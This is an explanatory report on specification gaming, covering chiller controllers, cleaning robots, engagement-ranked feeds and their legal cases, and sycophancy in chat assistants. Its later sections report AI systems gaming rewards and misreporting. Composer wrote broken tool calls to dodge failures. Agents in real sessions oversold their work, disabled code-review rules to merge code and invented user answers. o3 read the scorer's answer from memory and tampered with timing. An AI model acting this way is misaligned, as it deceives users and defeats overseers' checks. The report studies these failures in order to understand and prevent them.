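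Minimising energy use alone would put extra wear on the chillers. At one plant, running two chillers took more energy than running one when demand for cooling was low, and less when demand was high. At some level in between, both options use the same amount. If demand hovers around that level, a program that always picks the option that uses less energy will keep switching the second chiller on and off.

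The engineers barred the chillers from switching on and off more than once every two hours. The controller's model predicted only 15 minutes ahead, which was too short to tell whether the plant could run for two hours with one fewer chiller, so hand-written rules determined how many chillers to run. The plant also had to share running time fairly evenly among its chillers over several weeks. The engineers did not let the controller set the order in which the chillers switched on.

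For the remaining decisions, the controller evaluated up to 100,000 combinations of settings every five minutes, all of which had to satisfy 59 constraints on the settings themselves. It predicted the effect of each combination and discarded any that looked likely to break one of 24 further constraints on sensor readings, such as water temperature. It usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, with an allowance for uncertainty. If no combinations remained, the plant's old rule-based system took over.

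The trials lasted three months at each of two sites, and the new controller and the old system ran the plant on alternate days. Luo and colleagues compared hours with similar weather and demand, and found energy savings of about 9% at a university and 13% at a building with shops, flats and a clinic. The old systems had been tuned beforehand, so the gain over an average plant might be larger. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reasonably treats the results as two field experiments, not as proof of a lasting commercial rollout.

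The constraints were difficult to get right because the people who ran the buildings could judge whether a situation was acceptable but had never had to list every rule in advance. Some rules contradicted each other and left the controller with no permitted action. Others were strict enough to rule out efficient settings that the old system already used. Engineers found these errors by investigating cases where the controller produced no action and by comparing its choices with the old system's. They then relaxed the rules with Trane's help.

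A constraint on a sensor reading is reliable only if the sensor is accurate. In one case, the supply water had an upper limit of 45°F, and a chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the main supply sensor. The controller learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the main reading to exactly 45°F. Luo and colleagues count this as a useful discovery, which it was if the main sensor was accurate. If it was reading 2°F too low, the controller would have sent out water that was too warm without breaking any rule.

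Luo and colleagues measured energy use and how often the plant broke its constraints, but not wear. Three months would have been too short to learn much about wear, since chillers lose performance over months or years. The trials are good evidence that software can save energy within limits that engineers set, but it is still unknown whether those limits were enough to protect the machines.

### Penalties and constraints in cleaning robots

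Designers can discourage damage with a penalty, which subtracts points for unwanted behaviour but still allows it. In a popular anecdote about how this can fail, a hobbyist connected a neural network to a robot vacuum, rewarded it for speed and penalised it when its bumper sensors detected a collision. It learned to drive backwards, because it had no bumper sensors at the back. This is one person's account of a home project, not a documented experiment or a commercial failure, but the mechanism is plausible.

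*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) measures this kind of failure in a simulation. A robot moves around a grid of 25 squares, four of them dirty. It can carry dirt to a bin, one load at a time, or hide it under a rug. A cheap sensor counts the squares that don't look dirty, so hiding dirt raises the score as much as picking it up. Osei trained one robot on the sensor's score, with some extra guidance towards the dirt and the bin. The robot hid two patches of dirt and delivered none.

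Osei then trained another robot with a penalty of 2 points for hiding dirt or for still carrying it when time ran out, so hiding a patch now lost 1 point overall. This robot hid nothing and delivered two of the four loads. Its final sensor score was 23, the same as the first robot's, so a company watching only the sensor could not have told them apart.

The improvement came from the penalty together with demonstrations of honest cleaning, which made up half of each training batch. In an earlier version, the program accidentally overwrote the demonstrations during training, and the robot slipped back towards its old results. The improved robot also seems to have finished with one load undelivered, since Osei's accounts for the final run include one penalty even though the robot hid no dirt. The results come from one small layout, and Osei doesn't claim that they would carry over to others.

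Osei proves a stronger result for a hard constraint but does not test it on a trained robot. In this simulation, the gain in the sensor's score always equals the number of loads delivered plus the number of penalised acts. If the designer allows at most *K* penalised acts, the number of loads delivered must be at least the sensor gain minus *K*. When *K* = 0, each point gained on the sensor corresponds to one load of dirt delivered to the bin.

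With a constraint, the designer doesn't have to guess how large a penalty should be. With a penalty of 0.5, hiding dirt would still have been worthwhile. Luo and colleagues found it very hard to get specific penalty values for broken limits in the cooling plants, so they filtered out the offending settings instead. But a robot that never moves also satisfies Osei's constraint, so the designer still needs an objective that rewards cleaning. The guarantee also depends on having listed every way to cheat, which is feasible on a grid where dirt can only be hidden, carried or delivered. A constraint wouldn't have helped the hobbyist, because a strict ban on bumper contact would still have let the vacuum reverse into the furniture.

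## Clicks and ratings as the target: social feeds and chat assistants

Clicks and ratings come from people, which makes them less stable targets than travel time or energy use. What people click on depends partly on what the software has already shown them, so in both social media feeds and chat assistants, the software helps create the data it learns from. The evidence about feeds comes mainly from leaked documents, an outside audit and legal cases. The evidence about assistants comes mainly from OpenAI, which has explained two of its own mistakes in some detail.

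### How the loop works

Social media companies record which posts each user clicks on, lingers over or scrolls past, and use this data to train a model that predicts how the user will react to new posts. Engagement-based ranking then puts the posts with the highest predicted engagement at the top of the feed. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2023) describes Twitter's version in April 2023, which predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replies, retweets and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes.

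Each round changes the data for the next one. Suppose a feed starts with equal numbers of calm and angry posts, and users click on 10% of the calm ones and 12% of the angry ones. If the feed then sets each kind's share of the next batch in proportion to its clicks, angry posts make up about 55% of the feed after one round and 86% after ten, even though users' tastes haven't changed.

A ranked feed also changes how people behave. Users tend to follow accounts it shows them, and writers can learn to produce whatever it promotes. After a few years, even an unranked feed might contain more of the promoted material.

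Chat assistants have a similar loop, except that users rate answers and the company trains the assistant on the ratings.

### Facebook's points for emotional reactions

In late 2017, Facebook's users were commenting on, liking and resharing posts less than before. Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* describes internal documents from that December in which the company planned to rank posts by a new metric called "meaningful social interactions". The metric gave each kind of response a different number of points, with an emoji reaction, such as the angry face, worth five times as much as a like. According to Nieman Lab (2021), Facebook reasoned that an emoji reaction showed a greater emotional impression because choosing one took an extra step.

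Suppose a post about a friend's new baby gets 120 likes, and a post about a political argument gets 20 likes and 30 angry faces. If a like is worth one point and an angry face is worth five, the baby post scores 120 and the political post scores 170. The political post ranks higher, although fewer than half as many people responded to it and most of them were annoyed. The points measure how strongly people felt, but not whether they were glad to have seen the post. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, acknowledged that people can use reactions to show dislike.

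A Facebook employee warned early on that the change could produce a "higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content" and might let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, according to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*, which summarises *Washington Post* reporting. Nieman Lab describes a 2019 report which found that the new ranking had pushed up articles on divisive topics such as abortion, religion and guns, and that the angry reaction dominated many pages. It is hard to tell from reactions alone how much of this came from the ranking, since publishers also chose what to post and the news may have become angrier.

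Facebook eventually cut the value of an angry reaction to zero. *Facebook prioritized ‘angry’ emoji reaction posts in news feeds*, another summary of the *Post*'s reporting, says this had no effect on engagement. If that is right, the extra points for anger were not increasing engagement by then, and the company could probably have removed them sooner with little loss.

Removing the points is fairly good evidence that Facebook did not want a feed full of anger, but its aims were mixed from the start. Gizmodo, which published a set of the leaked ranking documents, reports that Zuckerberg presented the metric in January 2018 as a way to prioritise personal connection. Inside the company, the aim was to reverse falling engagement. A furious argument between strangers raises engagement considerably without fostering personal connection, so whether the change counts as specification gaming depends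 on which aim mattered more.

### What Twitter's users said they wanted

Milli and colleagues tested whether engagement ranking gives people what they would choose for themselves. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension. It collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and hid them during collection. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then rated both sets, mixed in random order. For each tweet, they judged the emotions it expressed, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also judged the leaning and whether the tweet was hostile to their opponents.

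The chronological tweets matter because they hold constant whom each person follows. Earlier studies had found that emotional posts get more engagement, but people might simply follow emotional accounts. The claim that YouTube's recommendations lead viewers to extreme channels is doubtful for a similar reason, because later studies found that viewers often arrived through subscriptions and links from other sites.

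The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the chronological ones in standard deviations, which measure how widely the ratings vary. Researchers often call a difference of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

| Participants' ratings | Ranked minus chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Strength of political leaning | +0.24 |
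| Hostility to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of those opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Participants very slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, but they wanted the political tweets in the ranked feed less than those in the chronological feed. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed, so an engineer who looked only at time spent would conclude that users liked the ranking, including its selection of political tweets.

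The researchers reasoned that platforms keep whichever ranking brings users back, so they expected the ranked tweets to leave people happier and less angry. Participants felt happier by 0.12 standard deviations, but they also felt angrier by 0.27 standard deviations, and sadder and more anxious.

This is good evidence about what the ranking selected, but much weaker evidence about any lasting effect on people's politics. The participants rated tweets at a single point in time, and they were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. Milli and colleagues also cite a 2023 experiment on Facebook and Instagram that changed the ranking of people's feeds for up to three months and found no significant effect on how they felt about the other side. That result isn't conclusive either, because the experiment couldn't measure how ranking changes what everyone else writes.

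### Why people click on things they would rather not see

Economists distinguish between revealed preferences, which are inferred from people's behaviour, and stated preferences, which are what people say they want. Online, the two can easily differ. Users click on an article before reading it, often in a fraction of a second. Viewing time records that something held a person's attention but not why. Most drivers slow down to look at a crash, so a feed that treated slowing down as a preference would show them more crashes.

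One explanation is that quick reactions come from automatic habits, such as attention to threats and to insults against one's own group, which a person might overrule on reflection. Milli and colleagues' results fit this explanation for political tweets, but less well for everything else, where the ranking did about as well as the chronological feed or slightly better.

Survey answers aren't necessarily a better guide than clicks to what people want. People may say they want serious documentaries and then never watch one, and choosing light entertainment instead isn't always a mistake. Surveys are most useful where people regret what they clicked on, or where the software has learned to exploit a reflex.

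To see what a survey-based feed might look like, Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets by the participants' own answers. A tweet scored 1 if the reader wanted to see others like it, 0 if the reader was indifferent and −1 if the reader did not want to see others like it. Each person's new feed contained the ten highest-scoring tweets of the roughly 20 they had rated. It contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the engagement feed, and less partisan content. These differences are more informative than people's preference for the new feed, which was inevitable because the feed was based on their own answers.

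Most of the political improvement in the survey feed came from showing fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. The feed contained less hostility towards the reader's own side, but the amount directed at opponents stayed about the same. It made no significant difference to how readers felt about either side. A feed that gives people what they say they want could therefore be more pleasant but also more one-sided.

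Changing how the feed breaks ties seems to help. Many tweets tie because there are only three possible scores, and the first version of the feed broke ties at random. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility to opponents, the feed contained much less of that hostility and did not show people more from their own side. This version no longer relies on users' preferences alone, since someone has to decide that hostility is bad, but that judgement applies only where users were indifferent.

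The simulation had only 20 tweets to choose from for each person, and the engagement ranking had already picked about half of them. A platform could choose from far more, including civil tweets from the other side that readers might welcome. But few users answer surveys, so a platform would have to train a model to predict the answers from clicks and other behaviour. The predicted answer would then be a new proxy, and optimising the feed for it hard enough can lead to the same over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured in reward models.

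Some users state their preferences by pressing a button, but a platform may give that feedback little weight. Loupia (2026), in *C'est quoi ces « rabbit holes » dans lesquels TikTok enferme ses utilisateurs*, reports that TikTok can keep suggesting weight-loss videos after a user has pressed "Not interested" under one.

### What courts and regulators have decided

Loupia's example comes from coverage of a case under the Digital Services Act, a European Union law that requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create and take reasonable steps to reduce them. In February 2026 the European Commission, which enforces the law, preliminarily found that TikTok had broken it through infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok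 had not properly assessed the harm these features could do to users' health, and its screen-time tools and parental controls seemed to do little to reduce it. The Commission also said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long children spend on the app at night and how often people open it.

TikTok's spokesperson called the findings a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction of our platform", as Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*. The company promised to challenge them by every available means. The maximum fine is 6% of the worldwide turnover of its parent company, ByteDance. ByteDance reportedly hoped for a turnover of up to $186 billion in 2025, which would put the maximum fine at about $11 billion.

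In November 2026 the Commission made a further preliminary finding against TikTok, this one more directly about the ranking loop. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) describes the practice at issue, which is repeatedly recommending similar videos based on what a user has watched. Someone who lingers over videos about sadness, isolation or body image can be shown a long and harmful sequence of them. The Commission considers that TikTok neither assessed this risk properly nor did enough to reduce it.

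The Commission had reached a similar preliminary view of Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, that July. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) says that users can easily dismiss Meta's time-management tools, including those on by default for teenagers. The Commission wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and to make its recommendations "less engagement-oriented". Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) argues that the announcement has a contestable legal basis and is better understood as strategic and symbolic. None of these findings is final, and the companies can still contest them.

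American courts have moved faster. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury held Meta and YouTube liable for running addictive apps that harm young users. Scientific American's *Do you think these social media apps are addictive?* describes the trial as the first of its kind. Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) quotes a campaigner who linked the verdict to one in New Mexico the day before.

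In August Meta agreed to settle claims by 51 states and territories, subject to court approval. The California Attorney General's office, which announced the proposed settlement, had alleged that Meta designed features that drive compulsive use by children and teenagers and misled the public about the risks. According to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion*, the company will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and another $5 billion if other major platforms adopt comparable protections for young users. In a statement quoted in The Korea Times' *Meta reaches $17 bil. settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026), Meta called safe and productive experiences for teenagers "an absolute imperative" and said it was building on its longstanding efforts.

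The settlement mostly limits how much young people use the apps. Orlando Weekly lists a daily time limit, automatic pauses and a block from midnight to 6 a.m. These limits don't change the ranking's objective, so a teenager could still spend all of the permitted time on the posts that the ranking predicts will be hardest to stop looking at. The Commission's request to Meta goes further because it would change the objective, although "less engagement-oriented" is vague enough that a small adjustment might satisfy the request.

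Meta agreed to tighten the daily limit further only if TikTok and YouTube adopt comparable measures. A platform that set stricter limits alone might lose users to its rivals, as a navigation company might if it gave drivers slower routes.

Engagement remains a measure of success. TechSpot's *Meta is bragging about how its AI keeps people on Instagram* describes a 2026 earnings call on which Meta reported that its largest-ever update to the ranking of Reels, Instagram's short videos, had increased Instagram sessions by 0.15%, or 1.5 million for every billion. The number of sessions doesn't measure whether users were glad they had opened the app.

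Harm that a company knowingly accepts isn't specification gaming, so the more the plaintiffs are right, the less these cases fit the term. A court can find a company liable without deciding what the company wanted its ranking to achieve, because liability depends on the harm and what the company did about it.

### How ratings produce flattery

Developers of chat assistants usually state their goal more plainly, which is to provide helpful and honest answers. They can't measure helpfulness and honesty directly across millions of conversations, so they rely partly on ratings. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes user ratings as a proxy for helpful conversation.

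Ratings often reach the assistant through a reward model trained to predict them. In a standard method, people choose between pairs of answers, and the reward model learns a score *r* for each answer such that

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)).

Suppose that when two answers are equally accurate, people choose the more flattering one 60% of the time. The reward model learns to score the flattering answer about 0.41 higher. Without other constraints, training the assistant on that score will push it to flatter almost every time, because the flattering answer always scores higher.

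Flattery can also outweigh correctness. Suppose errors are hard to spot, so people choose a correct answer over an incorrect one only 55% of the time when the tone is the same. Being correct then raises the log-odds of an answer being chosen by only 0.20. If flattery has a larger effect and the two effects simply add, people will choose a flattering wrong answer over a plain correct one more often than not.

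This tendency to please people at the expense of accuracy or good advice is called sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as a model's single-minded pursuit of human approval, often through overly flattering or agreeable responses. Users can't easily correct it through ratings, because the people it misleads are often the ones who give it a thumbs-up.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

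On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a markedly sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

OpenAI trains its assistants with several reward signals, which assess such things as whether an answer is correct, safe and likely to please. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

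Suppose, for example, that the primary signal scores a frank answer 8 and a flattering one 6, while the ratings signal scores them 5 and 9. The frank answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6 when the primary signal has 80% of the weight, but loses by 7.2 to 6.8 when it has 60%. The preference switches when the primary signal's weight drops below two-thirds, so several modest changes could each look harmless but together push the weight below that threshold.

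OpenAI's first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. The later account is more specific, but OpenAI called it an early assessment, and the thumbs data may have been only one of several causes.

OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test, which compares two versions on live users, seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive test results than to the testers' concerns and released the update.

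The A/B test was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy. It measured how people used the model, which version they preferred and how often they pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and OpenAI had used the same thumbs ratings as a reward in training the update. A model trained to win approval would therefore score well even if it was sycophantic. OpenAI needed a measure that the training had not rewarded, such as whether the assistant changes a correct answer when a user objects to it.

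By Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

This is one of the clearest commercial cases of specification gaming because OpenAI had already stated what it wanted. Its published description of how its models should behave discouraged sycophancy, and the company withdrew the update within days.

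Afterwards, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try new versions early. It also promised to block releases over problems with the model's behaviour, even when A/B results look good. That last promise is probably the most important, because it lets human judgement override a favourable metric. It is also the hardest to keep, because a few uneasy testers will sometimes be wrong and delays cost money.

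OpenAI pointed out that a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong. This suggests that it may be safer to use ratings to flag answers for someone to review than to treat them as a score to maximise.

### How the goblins spread

ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins came from the reward for its Nerdy personality. The case shows how a habit can outlast the reward that produced it, especially when a company trains new models on old models' answers.

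The first clue emerged after the release of GPT-5.1, when users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar and OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for both words to be included in the check. Use of "gremlin" had risen by 52% and use of "goblin" had risen more, but neither increase seemed especially alarming. OpenAI found the link to the Nerdy personality only after GPT-5.4, when mentions of the creatures became even more common.

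The shares that OpenAI published imply that Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses. If the model had merely picked up a fashion from the internet, the mentions should have been spread more evenly. The Nerdy personality's instructions asked for playful language, which explains some of the difference, and the reward that favoured creature words explains more.

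OpenAI then tracked the habit during training, with and without the Nerdy instructions. Mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases, although the reward applied only with the instructions.

Training a new model on an older model's answers can pass on the habit. Suppose 1% of a model's answers mention goblins, and the reward raises this to 2%. If the developer then uses those answers as training examples for the next model, that model may mention goblins in 2% of its answers before any reward applies. OpenAI searched the examples it had used to train GPT-5.5 and found many that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

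GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had the Nerdy personality, which OpenAI had retired in March 2026. OpenAI later filtered creature words out of its training data, which was practical because such words are easy to search for. A habit such as agreeing too readily could pass from one model to the next in the same way, but it would be much harder to notice because there is no single word to search for.

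### Refining posts without training

A language model's output can also shift towards what gets engagement without any further training. In a 2024 experiment, Pan and colleagues gave a language model the task of increasing engagement on Twitter. The model could see which of its previous posts had done best and write new ones accordingly. Its posts became more controversial, which increased engagement but also made them more toxic. The researchers call this in-context reward hacking because the feedback reaches the model through the text it reads while working, rather than through training.

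The experiment used a simulated audience, so it can't show how much real users would have rewarded the toxic posts, though the Twitter audit gives some reason to think they would have. The mechanism needs only a model, a goal and a record of past results, and any company that uses an assistant to run its social media account has all three.

Testing can also miss this problem, because it appears only after several rounds of feedback. A developer might check thousands of single posts and find them polite. The company that deploys the model is better placed to catch the problem, by comparing the tenth or twentieth post with the first and scoring them on something other than engagement.

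## Passing tests and keeping edits: AI coding agents

A coding agent is an AI system that reads and edits files, runs commands and checks the results with little help from a person. Its developers want it to write working code that suits the user. The usual proxies are whether the code passes automated tests and whether users keep the agent's edits. An agent can pass a test by tampering with it, and can avoid having edits rejected by not making them. Flattery is less useful for improving these measures than for getting a thumbs-up.

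### How Cursor trains Composer on its users

Cursor sells a code editor with a built-in agent, and trains a model called Composer to power it. Developers mostly train such models by reinforcement learning in simulated coding environments, which copy the computers and problems the model will handle in use. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write that Cursor also trains on live sessions because a person is much harder to simulate than a computer, and real users remove the need to guess how people will react.

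Each round of training starts with billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version of Composer. Cursor turns the users' responses into rewards, adjusts the model, and runs a set of tests to check that the new version isn't noticeably worse. If it passes, Cursor releases it. A round takes about five hours, so users can get several new versions in a day. The short cycle also means that the data comes from nearly the same model that Cursor is training, which reduces the risk of over-optimisation compared with using older data.

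The article doesn't give the reward formula, but it says part of the reward comes from the edits Composer makes. Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in A/B tests and found that the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often after this training. Users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses came 10.3% faster. The first two measures are sensible but imperfect proxies. A busy user may keep an edit without reading it, or delete a correct one because the plan has changed.

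### Broken tool calls

Composer reads files and runs commands by writing tool calls, which are requests in a fixed format that the editor can carry out. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call. Composer learned to write invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures from counting against it.

A simple scoring scheme shows the incentive. Let a success score +1, a failure −1 and a discarded attempt 0, and let *p* be the chance of success. Trying is worth

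*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1,

so a broken call, worth 0, pays better whenever *p* is below one half. At *p* = 0.3, for example, an honest attempt is worth −0.4.

Jackson and colleagues describe the broken calls as deliberate, but training can produce this pattern without any intention. Examples with broken calls are discarded, so they have no effect on the model. Honest attempts at hard tasks mostly fail, so training makes them less likely, and broken calls become relatively more common on those tasks.

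The discarded examples also disappear from the company's records. The table shows an agent with a 90% chance of success on easy tasks and a 30% chance on hard ones. Its tasks are split evenly between the two.

| | Attempts everything | Dodges the hard half |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 60% | 45% |
| Success rate in the examples kept | 60% | 90% |
| Average score if broken calls count as 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
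| Average score if broken calls count as −1 | 0.2 | −0.1 |

The dodging agent finishes a quarter fewer tasks, but its average score doubles, and it looks 50% better to anyone who reads only the surviving examples.

Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls and counting them as negative examples. If a broken call scores −1, trying is better whenever the chance of success, *p*, is above zero, because 2*p* − 1 is then greater than −1. Harsher penalties for bad code would have made the problem worse if Cursor had still discarded broken calls. With a score of −3 for failure, making a broken call would be better than trying whenever *p* was below three-quarters. Simulated cars have the same problem when they learn never to move because the penalty for crashing is too large.

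The loophole was in a data-cleaning rule that probably looked routine, not in the formula that scored the code. This is why Krakovna and colleagues' broad sense of "specification" is useful. Jackson and colleagues similarly warn that a model can exploit any step between collecting the data and computing the reward.

### Needless questions

Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request, since it wasn't penalised for code it didn't write. This was harder to fix because Cursor wants the agent to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never began to penalise questions, however many Composer had already asked. Without a correction, the share of responses that included an edit would have fallen steeply.

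A flat penalty for questions isn't enough. Suppose each question deducts 0.2 points for the user's time, and the other scores stay the same. When a request is ambiguous, asking might raise the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.8. The agent then expects to score 0.4 if it asks first, compared with −0.2 if it edits straight away. When a request is clear and the chance of success is already 0.8, asking lowers the expected score from 0.6 to 0.4. The penalty works in both cases. But if a clear request has only a 0.3 chance of success, an agent that asks a question and never makes the edit scores −0.2, which is higher than the −0.4 it expects from trying. The designer also has to count a request that never leads to an edit as a failure, which requires following the conversation to its end.

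Cursor caught the problem through monitoring and changed the reward function until the editing rate stabilised. The article doesn't describe the new formula or how the company found the broken calls. Both cases easily pass the three-part test for specification gaming, because Cursor rejected the behaviour its reward had produced.

### Whether users keep the agent honest

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users will notice the cheating because they have work to finish, so each attempted hack in effect serves as a bug report.

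That is true of some hacks. A user who asks for a feature and gets a broken command will be annoyed, and a company with good monitoring may hear about it within hours. But the annoyance corrects the model only if it affects the reward, and in Cursor's first case the company was discarding those sessions. Jackson and colleagues add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must lead to a better model. That condition is hard to meet, and it failed in both of their examples.

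An agent can also improve measures of user satisfaction by avoiding risky edits. Suppose an agent receives 100 requests and makes 80 edits, of which users keep 60, or 75%. If it learns to ask questions instead of making its 30 riskiest edits, it might make 50 edits, of which users keep 45. The rate rises to 90%, even though users get 15 fewer edits they want. Nothing suggests that this explains Cursor's A/B results, but it is a good reason to report how often an agent makes edits alongside how often users keep them.

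Most users currently respond to a suggested edit within an hour. Cursor expects future agents to work in the background for hours, so it would receive fewer responses, each about a complete piece of work. Judging finished work should reduce the agent's reward for asking needless questions, but the agent would also have longer to do something unwanted before anyone checked.

### What happens in real coding sessions

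Cursor's account explains a mechanism but gives no rates. The best field data comes from the research organisation Transluce, which published *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, an analysis of 8,600 real sessions, in August 2026. Transluce looked for overselling, in which the agent describes its work as more complete or better tested than it is, and monitor evasion, in which the agent weakens a check on its own work without the user's permission.

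A language model assessed each transcript against a detailed rubric, and a second model generated counterarguments to every verdict of "severe". "Severe" meant that the behaviour was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as sending unreviewed code into a live product. The rubric excluded honest mistakes and counted anything unknown as not severe.

In one severe case, a project required another person's approval before new code could be merged into the main version. The agent switched off that requirement, merged its own code and switched the requirement back on. It had told the user only that the automated checks had passed and that it was merging. In another severe case, an agent had to interview the user about a design, but the question tool was broken and returned sixteen empty answers. The agent invented an answer each time and saved them as the user's "decisions" in a document for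 other agents to follow.

Most of the sessions came from *SWE-chat*, a dataset of coding-agent sessions from open-source developers' public projects, and the rest were Transluce's own. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions and severe overselling in 1.8%. In Transluce's own sessions, the rates were 0.0% and 0.1%, each based on more than 3,600 sessions.

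The difference shows how much these rates depend on who uses the agent and how. One SWE-chat user accounted for almost half of the severe evasion cases, possibly because that user's projects had explicit rules about code review. If those projects made up only a small part of the data, the rate for everyone else was closer to 1%. But many sessions had no review process to evade, so the rate among sessions that had one must be higher than 1.9%. Lies of omission were also hard for the judge to detect, and some users may have been happy for the agent to skip a check.

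Only some of these cases are specification gaming. Removing the approval rule fits well, because the merge succeeded without the required review. So does a case in which an agent added a line to every test file in two folders to turn off error checking, because this was quicker than fixing the errors. Overselling doesn't always raise a stated score, although earlier training may well have rewarded false reports of success. Transluce attributes much of the severe evasion to overeagerness. Agents often described skipping a check as "pragmatic", particularly when they judged the change to be small.

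### What user reports can add

Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers a much larger set of complaints, with 3,607 public reports of AI agents misbehaving. The reports come from Hacker News, LessWrong and GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. A language model sorted them into categories, and one report can belong to several.

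The collection's name is misleading, because its compilers' own classifier labelled only 217 reports (6.0%) as reward hacking. In an essay of the same title, the compilers say they have over three thousand examples of it. The classifier labelled 45 reports as test tampering. The most common specific label was overeagerness, at 43.4%, and 17.2% of the reports involved destructive actions. Nearly four-fifths described negligible or minor harm, and 121 (3.4%) described severe harm.

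These percentages are shares of complaints, not of sessions. People rarely post about an agent that did its job, and nobody knows how many uneventful sessions there were alongside the 3,607 reports. A tool with ten times as many users as its rival and half the failure rate would still attract five times as many complaints. The site carries a warning that the reports are not verified events. A user angry about a deleted folder may not know or mention that the instructions were ambiguous.

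The reports are still useful for identifying kinds of failure, including ones that no benchmark covers. Their compilers argue that developers reward models for finishing tasks, so the models have learned that finishing brings more reward than leaving work undone to respect a safeguard. This explanation is quite plausible and close to the incentive in Composer's case, but researchers can't test it with complaints alone. They need tasks in which they control the agent's instructions and know what counts as cheating.

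### Telling a model not to cheat

The simplest remedy is to forbid cheating. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, tried this with o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest reasoning models, and reported the results in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). One of its programming tasks was to write code that ran as fast as possible. Instead of solving the task, o3 wrote a program that searched the computer's memory for the correct answer, which the scoring software had already worked out, and disabled part of the timing so that it appeared to finish almost instantly.

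METR added different instructions to another task and ran o3 20 times with each. In the results Rogero reproduces, o3 planned to cheat in 80% of runs with the original wording and in 80% when told not to cheat. It planned to cheat in 70% when told not to "reward hack", and also in 70% when told that the code would support research into Alzheimer's disease. The figure was 95% when o3 was told to use only methods the designer likely intended. With 20 runs each, differences of 10 points could easily be chance, so the rise to 95% doesn't mean that the instruction backfired. It is safer to conclude that none of the wordings helped much.

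METR asked o3 ten times whether the memory-searching plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. Ignorance therefore doesn't explain o3's failure, though it could explain that of the boat in CoastRunners, which had no concept of a race.

On one large set of tasks, o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs, and on another it cheated more than 43 times as often. METR suggests that the difference may be because the agent could read the entire scoring function in the second set, though those tasks may also have been harder.

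*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, published in May 2026, found instructions more effective. It tested models in eight settings, five of which didn't involve coding. In one, a sales agent could reach its quota only by recording invalid sales. In another, one of several tasks was an empty file, and an automatic check would accept any answer in the right format. Every leading model tested gamed the task at least some of the time in most settings.

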